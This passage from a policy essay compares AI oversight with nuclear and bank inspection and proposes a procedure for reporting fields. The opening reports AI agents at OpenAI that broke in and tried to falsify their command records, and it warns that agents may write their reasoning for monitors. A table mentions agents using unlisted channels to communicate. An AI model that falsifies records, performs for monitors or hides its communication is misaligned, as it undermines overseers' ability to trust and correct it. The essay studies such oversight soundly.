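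An inspector could try questioning the model, but only if the company has kept it available. After the break-in, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model involved, and said that even its own researchers couldn't use it. This was a sensible precaution, but it kept investigators from rerunning the model under different conditions to find out why it had behaved as it did. A regulator could require companies to keep a secure copy that inspectors can test.

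The written record may also become less trustworthy. The agents at OpenAI tried to falsify the record of their commands but didn't seem interested in changing their reasoning, apparently because they thought the test's scoring software wouldn't read it. If future agents expect someone to read their reasoning, they may write it with that reader in mind. So as AI does more of the research, inspectors will have to spend more time checking that the records are genuine and that the few people in charge understand them.

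### Nuclear regulators cut inspections

Governments can also shift the balance between forms and inspectors without any change in the technology or the data. In March 2026, the NRC's commissioners approved the most substantial changes to the inspection system since it began in 2000, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process*. The NRC (2026) estimated that the hours spent on baseline inspections, which every plant receives, would fall by 38 percent. Each operating plant will keep at least two resident inspectors.

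The NRC's reasons for the cuts were the industry's consistently good safety record, advances in technology, and instructions from Congress and President Trump to make oversight more efficient. It also wants to avoid duplicate requests and spend more time on what matters most for safety. Some of the cuts fit these aims well. The agency dropped five inspection procedures that had found few problems and moved their most important parts into others. Inspectors will be able to do one radiation inspection remotely because it relies mostly on documents and data.

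Other cuts are harder to justify by results. The procedure for checking how plants find and fix their own problems had produced more findings than any other. The staff wanted to replace its team inspection with smaller annual checks. The commissioners kept the team inspection, but with two inspectors every three years instead of four every two years, which cuts the average from two inspectors a year to two thirds of one. They also cut engineering inspections further than the staff had proposed, to once every three years instead of annually, and asked for a review of the results after 24 months.

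The NRC has also changed how inspectors decide whether a problem is serious enough to count as a finding. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) describes new numerical thresholds and fixed questions, in force since May 18. For example, if equipment that protects a plant from floods is degraded for more than 24 hours but less than 14 days, the finding is green. If staff disagree about how to classify a problem, a review board tries to settle it, and a director at headquarters must approve the result. These changes should make decisions less subjective and more consistent, but the flood threshold doesn't account for how likely a flood was while the equipment was degraded.

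Inconsistency was a problem. The Union of Concerned Scientists found that between 2022 and 2024, inspectors in the NRC's western and south-central region made more than twice as many green findings per plant as those in the southeast. Yet the organization opposes weaker oversight. It objects that the NRC doesn't increase oversight of a plant no matter how many green findings it receives. Grand Gulf in Mississippi had 27 in 2024 and stayed in the best category, alongside a plant with two. A Louisiana plant received a green finding for failing to carry out a program to deal with more than 2,500 corrosion problems, about 200 of them severe. In 2025, before the commissioners voted, the organization warned that weaker oversight could hide problems with safety culture until they caused a serious accident.

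Relying on a good safety record is risky, because Davis-Besse's owner had one too. The 24-month review is a useful safeguard, but it covers only engineering inspections. The commissioners have also left future changes to the staff, who can announce some of them in notes that the NRC doesn't always publish.

### Bank examiners turn to financial risk

Two of the three US federal bank regulators have also limited examiners' discretion. In August 2026, the OCC (Office of the Comptroller of the Currency) and the FDIC (Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation) issued a rule that took effect on November 2, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). The rule defines an "unsafe or unsound practice" as one that departs from accepted standards of prudence and either has materially harmed a bank's finances, is likely to do so, or is likely to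 create a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. It also sets standards for "matters requiring attention", the written notices used to tell a bank to fix a problem.

The change began before the rule was final. Bloomberg Law's *FDIC Tells Staff to Narrow Bank Examinations Ahead of Final Rule* reports that the FDIC told examiners to rewrite or close existing criticisms that didn't fit the new focus. Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve didn't join the rule but adopted similar standards through guidance. The Fed also changed its ratings so that a large bank can count as "well managed" even if its governance and controls are "deficient".

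The OCC and FDIC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) argues that examiners should put material financial risks ahead of policies, processes and documentation, because financial risks are more likely to make banks fail. It also calls for clearer and more consistent standards. American Action Forum's *Bank Supervision* expects the rule to reduce examiner overreach and the burden on banks, but warns that its success depends on how the agencies carry it out.

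Critics told the agencies that weak procedures can be an early sign of financial trouble. The agencies replied that the critics hadn't demonstrated this link and that it didn't match the agencies' experience. Examiners may still comment on weak procedures, but they can require changes only if the weakness meets the new standards.

Tarullo calls the exclusive focus on material financial risks "badly misguided", though he agrees that examiners sometimes insist on needless procedures. He also points out that outsiders can't tell what the agencies now count as mere process. That category might include checking the models banks use to estimate their losses. An error in those models may not matter until a crisis, and by then the officials who stopped the checks may have left.

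The failure of Silicon Valley Bank gives some support to both sides. Its examiners concentrated on how the bank managed the risk of running short of cash and overlooked how exposed it was to that risk, which supports the agencies. But when the bank's models gave bad results, it changed the models' assumptions instead of its business, and it had no chief risk officer for most of its last year. These failures of process appeared before depositors fled, so at this bank, at least, they were the kind of early sign the critics meant.

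An AI regulator would find it even harder to limit inspectors to measurable harm. A bank's losses eventually appear in its accounts, but a developer with poor safeguards may have no losses until a serious accident.

### Should AI oversight start with rules or inspectors?

Wills would start with broad discretion because many of the most serious risks are still speculative. He would hold off on rigid rules while the government builds expertise. Companies that cooperated could expect lighter treatment.

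AI Frontiers also puts inspectors first, but for a more ambitious purpose, an agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development. Each country's inspectors would work inside the other's AI companies, with read-only access to messages, work logs, code and data on chip use. The article argues that the two countries could begin without waiting for new monitoring technology, and that detecting forbidden training runs or research "may be largely trivial". That seems plausible for large training runs, which use many chips for a long time, but much less so for small research projects, because METR's team found it hard to understand one week of agents' work even at a company that was helping them.

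Supporters of fixed rules worry more about what officials will do with their discretion. One supporter of the new bank rule hoped that limiting examiners would prevent "debanking", in which banks close customers' accounts, allegedly under pressure from regulators. An official with broad powers over AI could similarly press a company to change its model's political answers and claim safety as the reason. A duty that starts automatically at a set amount of computing or spending leaves less room for this, but it misses any danger that lawmakers didn't think to measure.

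Discretion can also fail because officials don't use it. Tarullo describes how an agency's leaders can relax oversight by telling examiners to ignore certain practices, a "stealth deregulation" that outsiders may never notice. Changing a formal rule, by contrast, normally requires a public process. That difference has mattered more since June 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could remove members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. Tarullo expects the same reasoning to apply to the OCC and FDIC, and it would probably apply to a new AI agency too. So people who want strict oversight also have a reason to put some duties into numerical rules.

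Americans for Responsible Innovation combines the two approaches in its fictional account. Once a company crosses the computing and spending thresholds, a team of 10 to 12 examiners works there permanently. The team would notice if a safety evaluation suddenly took two weeks instead of six, and would ask why. In the story, government testers also get further than the company did in testing its new model's hacking abilities. The regulator later sets a minimum method for such tests, and every developer has 60 days to update its safety framework.

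Fixed thresholds make it harder for officials to exempt a favored company, and resident examiners can pursue problems that nobody expected. The story is an advocate's illustration, though, so it provides no evidence that the system would work. It also shows how requirements get added but not how they get removed. In banking, Tarullo found that even leaders who want rigorous supervision can weaken it by adding priorities. The priorities become a checklist, and examiners who follow it are safe from criticism, so they have little time or reason to investigate anything else.

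### A procedure for adding and removing fields

A regulator could avoid this by making it as easy to remove a field from the form as to add one. Inspectors would propose new fields after asking several companies the same question and getting comparable answers. Each proposal would define the field, name the records that could prove the answer, and describe the easiest way to improve the figure without reducing the risk. A named official would accept or reject it in writing within, say, 30 days. Companies would then try the field for two quarters before it became permanent enough for their answers to be compared.

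Every field would expire after two years unless the regulator renewed it. With six developers, two years is long enough to justify the work of designing a field if its definition holds. The regulator would review a field early if every company began giving the same answer or if inspectors found a loophole. It would have to publish its reasons for renewing a field or letting it lapse, so that officials couldn't quietly drop an inconvenient question.

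The table shows how the regulator might decide about four invented fields.

| Field | What inspectors found | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Share of agent runs monitored, by activity | The figures matched the logs at five of six companies | Renew, and correct the sixth company's figures |
| Number of unattended runs over 24 hours | Two companies restart their agents after 23 hours | Count the length of the whole task instead |
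| Score on a fixed hacking test | Every new model scores above 95 percent | Drop it, and have inspectors set new tasks until a harder test is ready |
| Number of messages between agents | Agents use channels that the form doesn't list | Keep the count for approved channels, and have inspectors search for others |

Inspectors would also check a sample of the answers on site. If six companies fill in 40 fields every quarter, they give 960 answers a year. Checking a tenth of these means 16 checks per company a year. If a company gives four false answers a year, inspectors who choose their checks at random have only about a 35 percent chance of finding at least one.

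Inspectors can do better by focusing on the answers that matter most. The five most important fields produce 20 answers per company each year. If all four false answers are among those 20 and inspectors make eight of their 16 checks there, their chance of finding at least one rises to about 90 percent. They should choose the other eight at random from the remaining fields, so that a company can't safely give false answers there. After finding a false answer, they should check the company's other answers on the same subject.

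Inspectors should also keep part of every visit, perhaps a fifth, free for questions unrelated to the form. Otherwise they will spend all their time checking existing fields and have few new ones to propose.
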